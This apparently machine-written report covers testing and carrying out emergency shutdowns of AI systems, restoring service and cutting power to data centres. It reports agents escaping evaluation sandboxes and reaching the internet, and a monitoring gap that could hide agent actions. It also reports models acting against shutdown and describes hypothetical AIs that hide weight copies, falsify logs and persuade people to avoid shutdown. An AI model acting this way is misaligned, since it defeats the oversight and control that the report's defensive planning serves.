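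A tabletop exercise tests decisions, not physical effects, so RAND's exercise can't show how much harm a shutdown would do or whether it would stop the agents. The result about side effects is still useful because it identifies information that experienced officials would want and wouldn't have. A follow-up could give some groups an estimate of the side effects, withhold it from others, and compare the measures they choose. That would require more than four runs and an unchanging scenario, whereas RAND adjusted its scenario slightly as it went along.

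A company can make its own exercise more demanding with little extra effort by having people actually carry out the small steps in the plan, such as calling the cloud operator's emergency number at three in the morning. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) already similarly requires algorithmic trading firms to test periodically whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in time, including outside trading hours.

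Google's experience suggests that testing a shutdown in advance is worthwhile. *Weathering the Unexpected*, a 2012 account of the company's disaster drills, reports that only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call during the first drill. In the next drill, more than 100 people found it, and Google discovered that the line could hold no more than 40.

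### Simulations

A simulation lets planners try a suspension at a scale nobody would attempt live. Suppose a suspension sends 1,500 new callers an hour to a telephone line that can answer 1,000. If everyone who doesn't get through calls again the next hour, 2,000 calls go unanswered in the fourth hour. If half of them give up each time, the number is about 940.

The simulation gives both answers in seconds, but it can't show which is closer to the truth, because that depends on how patient real callers are, which planners have to guess. It also leaves out any dependency planners don't know about. If nobody knows that the telephone line needs the same login system as the suspended model, the simulated line will keep working.

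Planners can check the simulation against past outages. If it can't roughly reproduce the queues from the last outage, they should stop relying on it until they know why.

### Copies of the system

A copy runs the same software as the live system but with invented customers and money, so testers can break it as often as they like. For the agent that pays suppliers, they could set up a copy of the accounts and payment systems and stop the agent 1,000 times at random moments. If the two sets of records disagree after 12 of those stops, the chance of an error is about 1.2% per stop. A planner could run this test in an afternoon and use the result instead of the 1% assumed in the worked example.

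EU trading rules require this kind of test. Under the European Commission's regulation, a firm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it uses. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2017), calls the function essential, particularly when a trading program isn't behaving as expected. Once a year the firm must test whether its systems and controls, including the kill function, can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. These tests must not affect live trading.

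Doubling the load makes sense because a firm is most likely to need the kill function when trading is frantic. But the rule doubles the firm's own past peak, and a faulty program that sends orders without limit, like Knight Capital's, may send far more than that. For AI agents, a harder test would be to cancel all their tasks while they are starting new ones as fast as the servers allow.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) acknowledges that the message test is fairly simple, but that testing the whole cycle, from creating an order to processing the completed trade, is harder. It asks for a reasonable level of assurance for the trading volumes.

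The regulation also requires a firm to be able to shut down its trading program without creating disorderly trading conditions, and to have a plan for the orders and positions that remain. The kill function cancels orders but doesn't sell what the firm has already bought. The firm's yearly stress test can only partly check that a shutdown would be orderly. A test on a copy can confirm that the orders disappear, but it can't show how other traders would react if a large firm's orders all vanished, since nobody in the copy has money at stake.

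Tests on a copy can be misleading in other ways too. *Weathering the Unexpected* warns that a copy's settings may differ significantly from those of the live system. Cloudflare's kill switch would have passed a test on a copy that ran only the company's newer software.

A copy can also be less isolated than its owners think. Knight's made-up market data stayed in use on a live trading desk after a weekend test, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation that was supposed to be contained. Testers should monitor the copy's outgoing connections from outside the copy and stop the test as soon as anything gets through.

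### One region or one group of customers

Engineers at chemical plants have long had to choose between a safe test and a complete one. An emergency shutdown valve may stand open for years and then have to close when something goes wrong. Closing it fully for a test normally means taking the process offline, as *Partial Stroke Tests*, by Nigri, Delle Site and colleagues, explains. Many plants therefore also use a partial-stroke test, which moves the valve only a little way and back. The valve usually moves 10% to 20% of its travel, depending on how much the movement would upset the process, according to Control Engineering's *Understand partial-stroke testing*.

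A partial stroke shows that the valve isn't stuck, but not that it would close completely. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, illustrates this with invented numbers. The valve develops an average of 0.016 dangerous faults a year. A partial test would find 0.009 a year, including sticking, and miss the other 0.007. A hidden fault lasts on average for half the interval between tests, so when the fault rate is low, the chance that the valve won't work when needed is about the fault rate times half the interval.

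If the plant tests the valve only when it shuts down every four years, that chance is 0.016 × 4 / 2 = 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months, or 0.25 years, changes it to

$$\frac{0.009\times 0.25}{2}+\frac{0.007\times 4}{2}\approx 0.001+0.014=0.015.$$

The partial tests more than halve the chance of failure. But even if the plant ran them every hour, the chance would still be 0.014, because the other faults go undetected until the full test.

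An AI provider that suspends its model for one small group of customers at a time is in the same position. In the earlier example of customers who all plan to switch to the same rival, suspending the model for 5% of them sends the rival 2 million requests an hour, which it handles easily. The provider could repeat this every week for years without discovering the overload that a full suspension would cause.

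The provider would find dependencies that nobody had listed, because real customers complain when something stops working. Netflix has deliberately caused failures in its live service for this purpose for many years. Its Chaos Monkey program switches off randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are there to deal with the results. In later experiments, Netflix broke one component for a small share of viewers and compared them with a similar group whose service it left alone. The experiment ended automatically if the affected viewers had noticeably more trouble starting videos. Without the comparison group, engineers could mistake an ordinary bad hour for an effect of the test, or the reverse.

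A provider testing a suspension could set similar limits. It might end the test if more than 2% of the group's payments go wrong, if customers wait more than ten minutes on the telephone, or after 30 minutes in any case. These values are only examples, and the provider should set its own before the test, because staff may be tempted to extend it once it is running. The provider also needs to know how quickly it can end the test. If switching the model back on takes an hour, a test stopped at 30 minutes will suspend the model for 90 minutes.

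### Full live drills

Google began deliberately breaking its own systems in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT* (DiRT stands for Disaster Recovery Testing). *Weathering the Unexpected* reports that the first tests had to be safe and cause no disruption, and that some were not very useful, but they got teams to take part.

Later, Google's engineers simulated an earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area by taking down a real data centre that ran many internal systems. Some teams tried to avoid the outage by moving their services to their desktop computers, but those were at the company's nearby headquarters in Mountain View, which the testers had also disconnected. Losing the data centre also disrupted the login systems in unexpected ways, which locked most teams out of their computers.

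Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over urgent work, but redirecting the alerts to them required a system that was down. A system for tracking internal approvals switched to another site, but it was useless there because everyone who could approve anything important was in Mountain View, including those who could have delegated their authority.

Each of these plans made sense on its own but failed because something else had failed too. Testing one service at a time would not have revealed that. Google therefore tests the smaller parts continuously and uses the large drills mainly to test the connections between systems and teams.

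Large drills also test whether people follow written procedures. In another Google drill, a data centre had to run on its generators for a long time and buy a lot of diesel while the usual approvers at headquarters were unavailable. The staff didn't know where to find Google's written procedure for emergency spending, and one employee offered to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card.

Google's drills have caused accidental outages and sometimes lost the company revenue. To limit the damage, technical staff from several areas review every test in advance, and each test needs a plan for reversing it. During the drills, experts in a command centre monitor all the tests and step in when one goes wrong. Hundreds of people take part over several days, so those who can fix an accident are already at hand, which makes a drill much safer than a real emergency but also less realistic.

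Google exempts services that its engineers already know would fail, since an outage would teach them nothing new. A team can't exempt its service by claiming that it would pass. An AI provider could treat a hospital with no fallback the same way, by leaving it out of the drill, recording a failure, and adding the missing fallback to the list of problems to fix.

A live drill also reveals only the problems that appear before it ends. In the worked example, hospitals can cope on paper for about 2 hours, so a 15-minute suspension of the model for everyone would end long before any hospital was in trouble. It would still cost about $8.4 million, mostly for the restart. A three-hour drill would be long enough to show how hospitals fare past that limit, but it would cost about $24 million and could endanger patients. It would be better to test the hospitals' paper procedures separately, one ward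 at a time, with the model still running and a colleague standing by who can look things up.

Chemical plants can save their full valve tests for when the process is down anyway. AI providers get similar opportunities during planned maintenance, model retirements and accidental outages, and they should have people ready to record what breaks. Some measures, such as cutting a region's power, are too harmful to drill live.

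### What a clean record proves

The $3/n$ limit on the failure rate after $n$ clean uses of an emergency measure applies to drills too, if they are independent and representative. It is too rough for a handful of drills, though. The exact 95% upper bound is $1-0.05^{1/n}$:

| Clean drills in a row | Time needed at one a quarter | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 year | 53% |
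| 12 | 3 years | 22% |
| 30 | 7.5 years | 10% |
| 300 | 75 years | 1% |

After a year of faultless quarterly drills, the shutdown might still fail half the time. Running thirty drills would take more than seven years, and the company will have replaced its model many times by then. Drills can't realistically prove that shutting down an AI system is highly reliable, but they are much better at finding fixable faults.

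One failure in thirty drills raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 15%. If the company then repairs the fault, the true rate has presumably fallen, but the thirty drills tested the system before the repair, so strictly the company should restart the count.

It is also easy to overstate how independent the tests are. A provider that suspends thirty customer groups on the same afternoon learns something useful about thirty sets of fallbacks, but it tests its own off switch under only one set of conditions. All thirty tests could miss a fault that appears only under heavy load.

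A different calculation helps in deciding how often to drill. Suppose $r$ new dependencies appear each year, evenly spread, and each drill finds them all. The number undiscovered rises from zero just after a drill to $r\times T$ just before the next, where $T$ is the interval in years. The average is

$$\frac{r\times T}{2},$$

which has the same form as the formula for the valve. With four new dependencies a year, an average of 2 are undiscovered at any time if the company drills once a year, 0.5 if it drills quarterly, and 0.17 if it drills monthly.

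The assumption that each drill finds every fault is doubtful. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* lists reasons why tests of safety equipment often miss faults. Testing some parts would destroy them or expose workers to danger. Other parts can't be tested normally while the plant is running, some kinds of failure can't be tested for directly, and sometimes the test method isn't good enough.

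Suppose that one of the four new dependencies each year can be found only in a full shutdown, and that the company carries one out every four years. With quarterly partial drills, the average number of undiscovered dependencies is then 3 × 0.25 / 2 + 1 × 4 / 2, or about 2.4. Monthly partial drills would lower it only to 2.1. Keeping the quarterly drills but carrying out a full shutdown every two years would lower it to 1.4.

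HSE's example also includes a rule of thumb that the test interval in years, multiplied by the number of real emergencies expected each year, should be much less than one. Otherwise people are likely to discover a fault only during a real emergency. If a provider expects to suspend a model once every two years, quarterly drills give 0.125, which is reasonable. But HSE applies the rule to the longest interval, so if the provider runs a full drill only every four years, the result is 2, which is too high. An AI provider's expected number of emergencies is little more than a guess, so a result close to one should count as a failure.

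### Why results expire

A drill tests the system and its users as they are on that day. The EU's trading rules address this by requiring firms to repeat the stress tests every year and to test again after a substantial change to their trading system or to their access to a trading venue.

ESMA's non-binding 2026 briefing suggests that such a change might include new decision rules, a move into new markets, a different outside supplier, a retrained machine-learning component, or any change to the kill switch's logic. The briefing also warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a large one that nobody has tested. If ten successive updates each increase the work a hospital gives a model by 5%, together they increase it by 63%.

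An AI provider knows when it replaces a model or gives its agents a new tool, so it can schedule a new drill for each change. It usually doesn't know when a customer lays off the clerks who would have taken over in a shutdown. Drills at regular intervals are the main protection against that, unless contracts require customers to report such changes, and a customer may not think to tell a software supplier about layoffs.

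A new model may have to be shut down before its first drill. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when the government's order arrived, so even a provider that held monthly drills would probably not have run one on it yet. A provider can test a new model's off switch and rollback on a copy before release, but it can test customers' fallbacks only after customers have started using the model.

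### Announced drills

People prepare for a drill they know about. Managers put their best staff on duty, customers finish urgent work the day before, and users avoid starting long agent tasks just beforehand. The drill then goes well, partly because few people are using the system when the provider suspends it.

Google guards against this by barring key staff, experts and leaders from helping during some tests. In the most recent drill that *Weathering the Unexpected* describes, Google brought down several groups of servers, network hubs and offices without notice. Most of the tests ended without much trouble, which is stronger evidence than success in an announced drill would have been. But by then Google had spent several rounds fixing the faults that easier drills had found. An unannounced drill is a bad first drill because it causes the most disruption, and does so when the largest number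 of simple faults remain to be found.

As a compromise, the provider can announce a period and keep the exact time secret. If customers know that a suspension will come sometime in March, they can check their fallbacks, but they can't keep extra staff on duty all month. The people responsible for safety at each customer should know the exact time and have the power to call off the drill.

Some models have also acted against shutdown in experiments, so a smooth drill may not predict how a real shutdown would go.

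### Who should bear the harm of a live test

Google accepts that its drills sometimes cause problems for users, while the EU keeps trading firms' stress tests away from live markets. Both positions are reasonable, because Google itself bears much of the harm from a bad drill, in lost revenue and working days, whereas a trading firm that bungled a live test could move prices for people who had no part in it. Suspending an AI model as a test is closer to the trading case, because the provider may lose little compared with its customers and their customers.

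The provider should normally pay for losses caused by live drills, because it chooses when to test and for how long. If it has to compensate people, it will want to find as many faults as possible on a copy of the system first, but it will also want to hold fewer live drills. It therefore shouldn't be the only one deciding how many are enough.

A provider can avoid imposing a test on customers who object by asking for volunteers, perhaps in return for a lower price. But volunteers are likely to be the customers with good fallbacks, so testing only them would lead the provider to underestimate the effects on everyone else. If contracts mention drills from the start, the provider can choose customers at random instead. The drills could still affect people who never signed a contract, such as a supplier waiting for a customer's payment.

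A provider shouldn't suspend a live service for a drill if someone could be harmed before the drill ends, even if the hospital or factory has agreed to it and would be compensated. The dependencies with the worst possible consequences therefore get the least realistic tests. A planner should mark them as untested on the dependency map and use the pessimistic end of their range when estimating the effects of a real suspension.

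## Restoring service after a shutdown

Every drill and real emergency measure ends with someone switching the system back on, and restarting can take much longer than stopping. On 20 October 2026, one of Google's London data centres lost power for 80 minutes. Many storage devices had shut off abruptly and had to recover first, so engineers held back other services that would have made the problem worse. Most customers waited a little over six hours from the power loss for service to return, according to Google Cloud (2026).

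In the worked example, the suspension costs $7 million an hour once the hospitals' fallback has run out. At that rate, a four-hour delay in restoring service adds $28 million, four times the cost of the restart itself.

Work also piles up during the stop. Suppose tasks arrive at a rate of $\lambda$ an hour and the system can complete $\mu$ an hour. If nobody gives up, a stop of $T$ hours leaves $\lambda T$ tasks waiting. The system has to clear them while new ones keep arriving, which takes

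$$\frac{\lambda T}{\mu-\lambda}\ \text{hours}.$$

A system that normally runs at 50% of its capacity needs one hour to catch up for every hour it was off, and one that runs at 80% needs four. Most people who wanted an answer from a chatbot will have given up by then, but an agent's scheduled tasks stay in the queue. After a network failure in Oregon in August 2026, Google Cloud was answering live requests again within 2 hours and 22 minutes, but services that process queued work stayed slow until they had cleared their backlogs (Google Cloud, 2026).

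### Google Cloud, June 2025: an overload on restart

Google Cloud uses a program called Service Control to check whether each customer request is authorized and within quota. On 29 May 2025, engineers added a new quota check and an emergency switch, or "red button", to turn it off. They released the code one region at a time, but the new check ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none did during the release.

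According to Google's incident report, reprinted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a policy with blank fields entered the database at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June and spread to every region within seconds. Service Control crashed when it read the blank fields, then restarted and crashed on them again. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had the red button ready after about 25. They finished applying it everywhere within 40 minutes, and smaller regions recovered first.

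In us-central1, one of the larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database table they all had to read. Engineers limited how many copies could start at a time and sent some of the traffic to other databases. Full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Several products had backlogs and similar problems for up to an hour after the main fault ended, according to Google's shorter first report, quoted in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*.

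The emergency switch worked. A trial of it in a small region would probably have gone well, because the overload appeared only where many copies depended on the same table.

The failure also disrupted the tools needed for recovery. Google's public status page was down, so Google didn't post its first notice until about an hour after the crashes began. At GitLab, which hosts software projects on Google Cloud, staff couldn't open their handbook. They struggled to remember whom to contact and which customer number to give Google, according to GitLab's *Incident Review*. A recovery plan should be kept somewhere the shutdown can't affect, and a printed copy is enough.

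### Staggering the return

A restart overload can last indefinitely. Suppose 10,000 servers restart together, and each needs one record from a database that can answer 100 requests a second. A server that gets no answer within 30 seconds sends its request again. In the first 30 seconds, the database answers 3,000 servers. The other 7,000 send new requests, which queue behind their old ones. The database spends the next 70 seconds answering the expired requests, and by then the new ones have expired too, so no more servers start even though the database is running at full speed.

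In October 2025, a fault in a database's address records disrupted Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) reports that engineers repaired the fault after 2 hours and 37 minutes. The system that manages AWS's physical servers then had to reconnect to a huge number of them at once. The attempts timed out before it could complete them, and each failure added work to the queue, a condition engineers call congestive collapse.

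AWS had no established procedure for clearing the queues. Engineers tried several remedies before they succeeded by limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines. A second backlog then formed in the network settings for new servers. Customers could not launch servers normally until 14 hours after the fault began, which was more than 11 hours after the repair. AWS is now building tests of the recovery process.

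The remedy is to spread out the restarts. If each of the 10,000 servers waits a random time of up to 200 seconds before its first request, the database receives about 50 requests a second, and all the servers are running in under four minutes.

That works if somebody knows how much load the database can handle. If nobody does, engineers can use randomised exponential backoff, which Service Control lacked. After its $k$th failed attempt, a server waits a random time between 0 and $2^k$ seconds. After seven failures the maximum wait is 128 seconds, so even if all 10,000 servers were still trying, they would send only about 78 requests a second. Doubling the maximum wait eventually brings the load below the database's limit, whatever it is. The randomness matters as much as the doubling, because servers that all waited exactly 128 seconds would retry together and overload the database again.

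An AI provider can build these delays into its own software but can't rely on every customer's agents to wait, so it also needs to limit how many requests it accepts and discard those that have expired. It could also hold back background jobs so that requests needing a quick answer get through first, as AWS did during its recovery.

### Saving the evidence

Responders should save the evidence, including any queued tasks, before they restart anything. AWS used its restarts to clear the queues, but on a server that runs AI agents, the queue may be the only list of what the agents were about to do.

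The evidence includes the logs, the queues, the agents' instructions and permissions, and, if the machine is still on, the contents of its memory. Responders have to turn off any automatic deletion of old logs, and they should copy the evidence to storage that the AI system has never been able to alter.

The provider should also keep the original model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. Logs can show what the model did, but investigators need the same model to find out whether it would do the same thing again. If the provider keeps only a corrected version, nobody can check whether the tests that version passes would have caught the original fault.

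A saved copy of a dangerous model is still dangerous if someone steals it or runs it carelessly. The provider can keep it encrypted and off the network, and require two people to open it. Saving evidence also takes time. If responders would have to leave a harmful system running to copy its memory, they should stop the system and accept the loss of that evidence.

### Confirming that the danger is gone

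Containing a dangerous AI system doesn't eliminate it. Gruetzemacher therefore puts a separate step, threat neutralisation, between containing the system and lifting containment. If responders skip this step, lifting containment recreates the conditions in which the danger arose, and an adversarial system may have learned from its failed attempt.

After an accident, this step can be simple, such as disabling the mechanism through which several agents were coordinating. Gruetzemacher suggests then restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until responders verify that the threat is gone. AWS took a similar precaution with ordinary software, turning off the faulty automation worldwide and restoring the database service without it.

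An adversary is much harder to rule out. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI system that has hidden pieces of its weights on consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system when the authorities relax containment. Nobody has reported such a case. If it happened, weeks without activity would not show that the system was gone, because the program would stay inactive until containment was relaxed. Responders would have to find the hidden copies, replace the infrastructure, or leave some restrictions in place indefinitely. Gruetzemacher thinks replacement is unlikely unless the damage has been close to existential.

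OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is a rare public example of a developer running safety checks before resuming training. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of the kind OpenAI had stopped. The company also had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

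OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit, and it is the company's own judgement. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

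### When to stop checking

The eleven-day suspension was tolerable because few people outside OpenAI depended on models in training. At the hourly losses in the worked example, suspending a public model for that long would cost about $1.8 billion, although many users would find substitutes sooner. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that containment does more damage the longer responders work on the threat.

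For financial losses, another hour of checking is worthwhile if

$$\Delta p \times H > \ell,$$

where $\Delta p$ is how much that hour's work should reduce the chance of the danger returning, $H$ is the loss if it does return, and $\ell$ is the cost of another hour without service. Suppose a recurrence would cost $1 billion. If the next hour of checks should cut its probability by 1 percentage point, the benefit is $10 million, more than the $7 million the hour costs. If the checks are running out of things to find and would cut it by only half a point, the benefit is $5 million, and it is time to return. Some risk may remain at that point. But if responders have learned nothing because the right test isn't ready, they should compare the benefit of the whole test with the cost of waiting for it.

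The rule is less helpful for a possible catastrophe. With a large enough $H$, almost any check justifies almost any delay, and nobody can estimate $H$ well. Reducing the harm from waiting is then more useful. Responders could give hospitals a different model that they trust, or replace the original measure with one that does less harm. In Gruetzemacher's example of such a replacement, authorities restore the electricity but keep the networks disconnected, which might still be enough to contain the AI system.

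Under pressure to restore service, people may also want to bypass a safeguard. After the June 2025 failure, Google promised to let requests through whenever a Service Control check fails. That is reasonable for a quota check, but doing the same when an AI safety filter fails would mean answering dangerous requests. Google Cloud reported that in February 2026 a faulty change to the safety filter used by all Gemini models caused errors for customers for almost two hours. Bypassing the filter might have restored service sooner, but it would have removed the protection. A provider should decide before an emergency whether anyone may bypass its safety filter.

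### Reconciling interrupted actions

Stopping an agent doesn't undo the changes it has already made. Gulf News advises staff to check unfinished transactions, correct records and find out whether scheduled work is still active before restarting.

For each interrupted action, staff have to decide whether to complete it, undo it or leave it alone. They can't rely on the agent's log alone. If the agent sent a payment and stopped before recording it, the payment won't be in the log, and a restarted agent might pay again. Staff should check the payment system or the bank. Giving every payment a unique number also helps, because the receiving system can then reject a second payment with the same number.

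In the worked example, about 50 of the 5,000 interrupted payments go wrong, but nobody knows which 50. Checking all 5,000 by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 417 hours. A program that compares the two sets of records could find the mismatches in minutes, so people would only have to examine those. The provider can write the program and test it on a copy of the system before a shutdown happens.

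Staff must also reconcile the system's records with the work done under the fallback. Clerks may have paid some of the invoices by hand during the suspension, and hospitals will have paper notes to type in. If the agent restarts before staff have entered this work, it will act on out-of-date records. After the AWS failure, customers of Amazon's call-centre service could take calls again on 20 October, but AWS expected to need until 28 October to fill in all the missing data.

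### Returning in stages

The provider can then bring users back a group at a time, with limited permissions at first. For the invented model, the stages might be:

| Who gets access | What the model may do | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's staff, on a copy | Everything, with invented money | The test that exposed the danger no longer does |
| 1% of office users | Answer questions | Errors stay below a preset limit for an hour |
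| Hospitals, then all office users | Answer questions and draft actions for a person to approve | Waiting times are normal and the backlog is shrinking |
| Companies whose agents make payments | Make small payments | The two sets of records agree for a full day |

The users who most need the model, such as hospitals, are the least suitable for testing it. Under this plan, a few office users therefore get service back first for a short trial, followed by hospitals and then the remaining office users.

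Staff should also check which software version the restored machines are running. During the London recovery, some of Google's machines couldn't reach the site that supplies their software and started with an older version. In an AI emergency, an older version could be the faulty one.

A first stage without faults gives only limited reassurance. If the model normally handles 40 million requests an hour and the first stage restores service to 1% of users, they will send about 400,000 requests an hour. By the $3/n$ rule, even if no faults appear in that hour, the model could still have a fault rate of one in 133,000 requests, or about 300 faults an hour once everyone is back. An adversarial model might also behave well until it regained its permissions. The provider should therefore keep watching for the original problem after the last stage and keep the emergency measure ready to use again.

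### What to settle beforehand

Gulf News recommends agreeing, before an incident, on who can approve a restart. Technical staff may know how to disconnect a system, but business and risk staff know more about what the interruption affects, so the decision needs both. Gruetzemacher wants two people to authenticate themselves physically before a power system restarts. The same arrangement would suit a dangerous AI model. One person should be able to stop it, but restarting it should require two people, at least one of whom has no stake in the provider's revenue.

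The people who approve the return also need written criteria for the evidence. These could include a named test the system must pass, a limit on unresolved transactions, and a check of the repair by someone outside the team that made it. The government's order against Fable 5 applied "until further notice" and gave no such criteria, so during the 19 days the public went without the model, customers could not judge how close it was to returning.

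Finally, the provider needs to know the longest outage each critical user can bear. Subtracting the time needed to restore service gives the time responders have to decide. If a hospital can manage for 2 hours and restoring service takes 90 minutes, they have 30 minutes. Under the staged plan above, the trial with office users alone takes an hour, and the checks before it could easily take another. The hospital therefore needs a fallback that lasts longer than 2 hours, or a separate model that the same emergency won't take away. If the danger is still there when the time runs out, the model should stay off, and the hospital should postpone operations and send urgent patients elsewhere, under arrangements made in advance.

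## Cutting power, networks or the internet

No one will black out a region or shut down the internet as a test, so planners have to estimate the side effects of the largest emergency measures from partial tests, models and past accidents. They also have to consider whether these measures would stop the AI system at all.

### Cutting power to a data centre

If an AI system escaped its operator's control today, American officials could not quickly and lawfully cut off its electricity, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026).

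Colgan and colleagues treat a power cut as the last of six steps. The first five are monitoring, voluntary disconnection from networks, a shutdown of the model by its developer, a shutdown of the site by its operator, and compulsory disconnection from networks. Officials would cut the power only if all of these had failed. They argue that a capable AI system could cause several of the failures itself, for example by falsifying its monitoring data or by persuading the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

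In their scenario, a medium-sized company licenses an advanced model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations, and runs it in a colocation data centre, a building where many companies rent space for servers. The developer cannot switch off the adapted agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It keeps creating new credentials, so nobody has a complete list to revoke, and it sends the company false logs.

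The scenario is deliberately moderate because in a catastrophe officials might ignore the legal obstacles, and an agent that could copy itself elsewhere before anyone could order a power cut would probably survive it. Cutting power makes most sense when the agent is in one known building. Even then, every tenant loses grid power, so an estimate of the side effects has to include companies that have nothing to do with the agent.

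Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. Officials may not find the right machines, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so it could be at any of many smaller, less visible sites. Backup power could also keep the machines running, as it did in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection. Legal and institutional uncertainties would cause further trouble, and if companies didn't cooperate, officials would realistically have to go to court. Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it.

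Backup power can keep a data centre running for days. *Data Centers and Outages*, a personal newsletter by Gottlieb that cites the state's environmental agency, reports that data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, ran on it for several days after a substation fire in summer 2025. A planner can estimate how long a particular site would last from its power draw and fuel supply. Suppose a data centre draws 30 megawatts, its generators burn 0.25 litres of diesel per kilowatt-hour, and its tanks hold 360,000 litres. It burns 7,500 litres an hour, so it can run for 48 hours, or longer if fuel lorries keep arriving. If officials cut power to the whole district, homes and traffic lights would be out for those two days while the AI system kept running.

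Some AI sites don't use the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) names OpenAI, its partners Oracle and Crusoe, and Elon Musk's xAI among the companies that have pursued on-site power. When a small off-grid site in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours, it ran on diesel generators, and residents complained of burning lungs and noise. Cutting a data centre's main supply can therefore pollute the air, even when the computers stay on.

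To stop the computers, someone also has to shut off the generators and batteries, and the site's operator is best placed to do that. But officials would be cutting the grid connection because the operator had refused to shut the computers down or couldn't be reached.

### When data centres leave the grid together

Grid operators must balance supply and demand every second. If a large consumer suddenly disconnects, generation exceeds demand, so the frequency of the alternating current rises. Voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. Operators have long planned for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for the sudden loss of an equally large amount of demand.

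On 10 July 2024, roughly 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand dropped off the grid in the eastern United States. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's main grids, investigated the incident. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes how a device that protects against lightning failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment kept trying to switch the line back on, which caused six faults in 82 seconds. During each fault, the local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. The six dips lasted about a third of a second in total.

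The data centres' own equipment had switched them to backup power; the utilities hadn't disconnected anyone. Batteries usually power a site through a short dip, and then the site returns to the grid. But equipment at some sites also counts the dips. Typically, after three within a minute, it switches the site to backup power until staff reconnect it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and didn't return for hours.

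The grid's frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz to 60.047 and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage peaked at 7% above its nominal level, and operators lowered it by switching off equipment that had been supporting it. NERC judged that neither rise was dangerous but warned that the risk would increase as data centres grow. It also warned that reconnecting a large block of demand all at once can unbalance the grid again.

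If frequency rises in proportion to the demand lost, losing ten times as much would raise it by about half a hertz. That's only a rough guide, since the response depends on which power stations are running. The rise in voltage can't be scaled up this way because it depends on where the data centres are and how the surrounding lines are loaded. High voltage can also be the more urgent problem. In the blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal, power stations disconnected as the voltage climbed, which pushed it higher still, and within seconds most of the peninsula had no electricity. Data centres didn't cause that blackout.

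In the 2024 event, the grid lost the data centres' demand when they switched to backup power. Suddenly cutting grid power to stop an AI system could likewise disrupt the grid while the system keeps running on backup power.

A deliberate cut could be more gradual. If operators removed 1,500 megawatts over half an hour, demand would fall by 50 megawatts a minute and power stations could adjust. But an AI system that noticed the cut starting would have half an hour's warning.

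NERC has become more worried since 2024. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) mentions several incidents in 2024 and 2025 in which more than 1,000 megawatts of demand reportedly left the grid at once. NERC (2026) acknowledged that planning studies had not predicted such losses. In May 2026 it issued *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, an alert listing seven actions it considers essential. Grid companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but the alert didn't oblige them to take the actions.

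Binding rules are being developed. In July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards (Patel, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, 2026). Later that month there was another incident on the grid that PJM operates in a region stretching from Chicago to the East Coast. PJM cited it when proposing rules to keep data centres connected through short disturbances (The Vanguard USA, *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*, 2026). NERC's standards passed their final ballot in October, and in November NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

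The standards that passed the ballot cover sites of 50 megawatts or more that are connected at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In May, NERC was planning to register sites of 20 megawatts or more. The higher threshold may be sensible for protecting the grid, but it could leave out many of the smaller sites where Colgan and colleagues think an escaped agent might run.

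### Shutting down the internet

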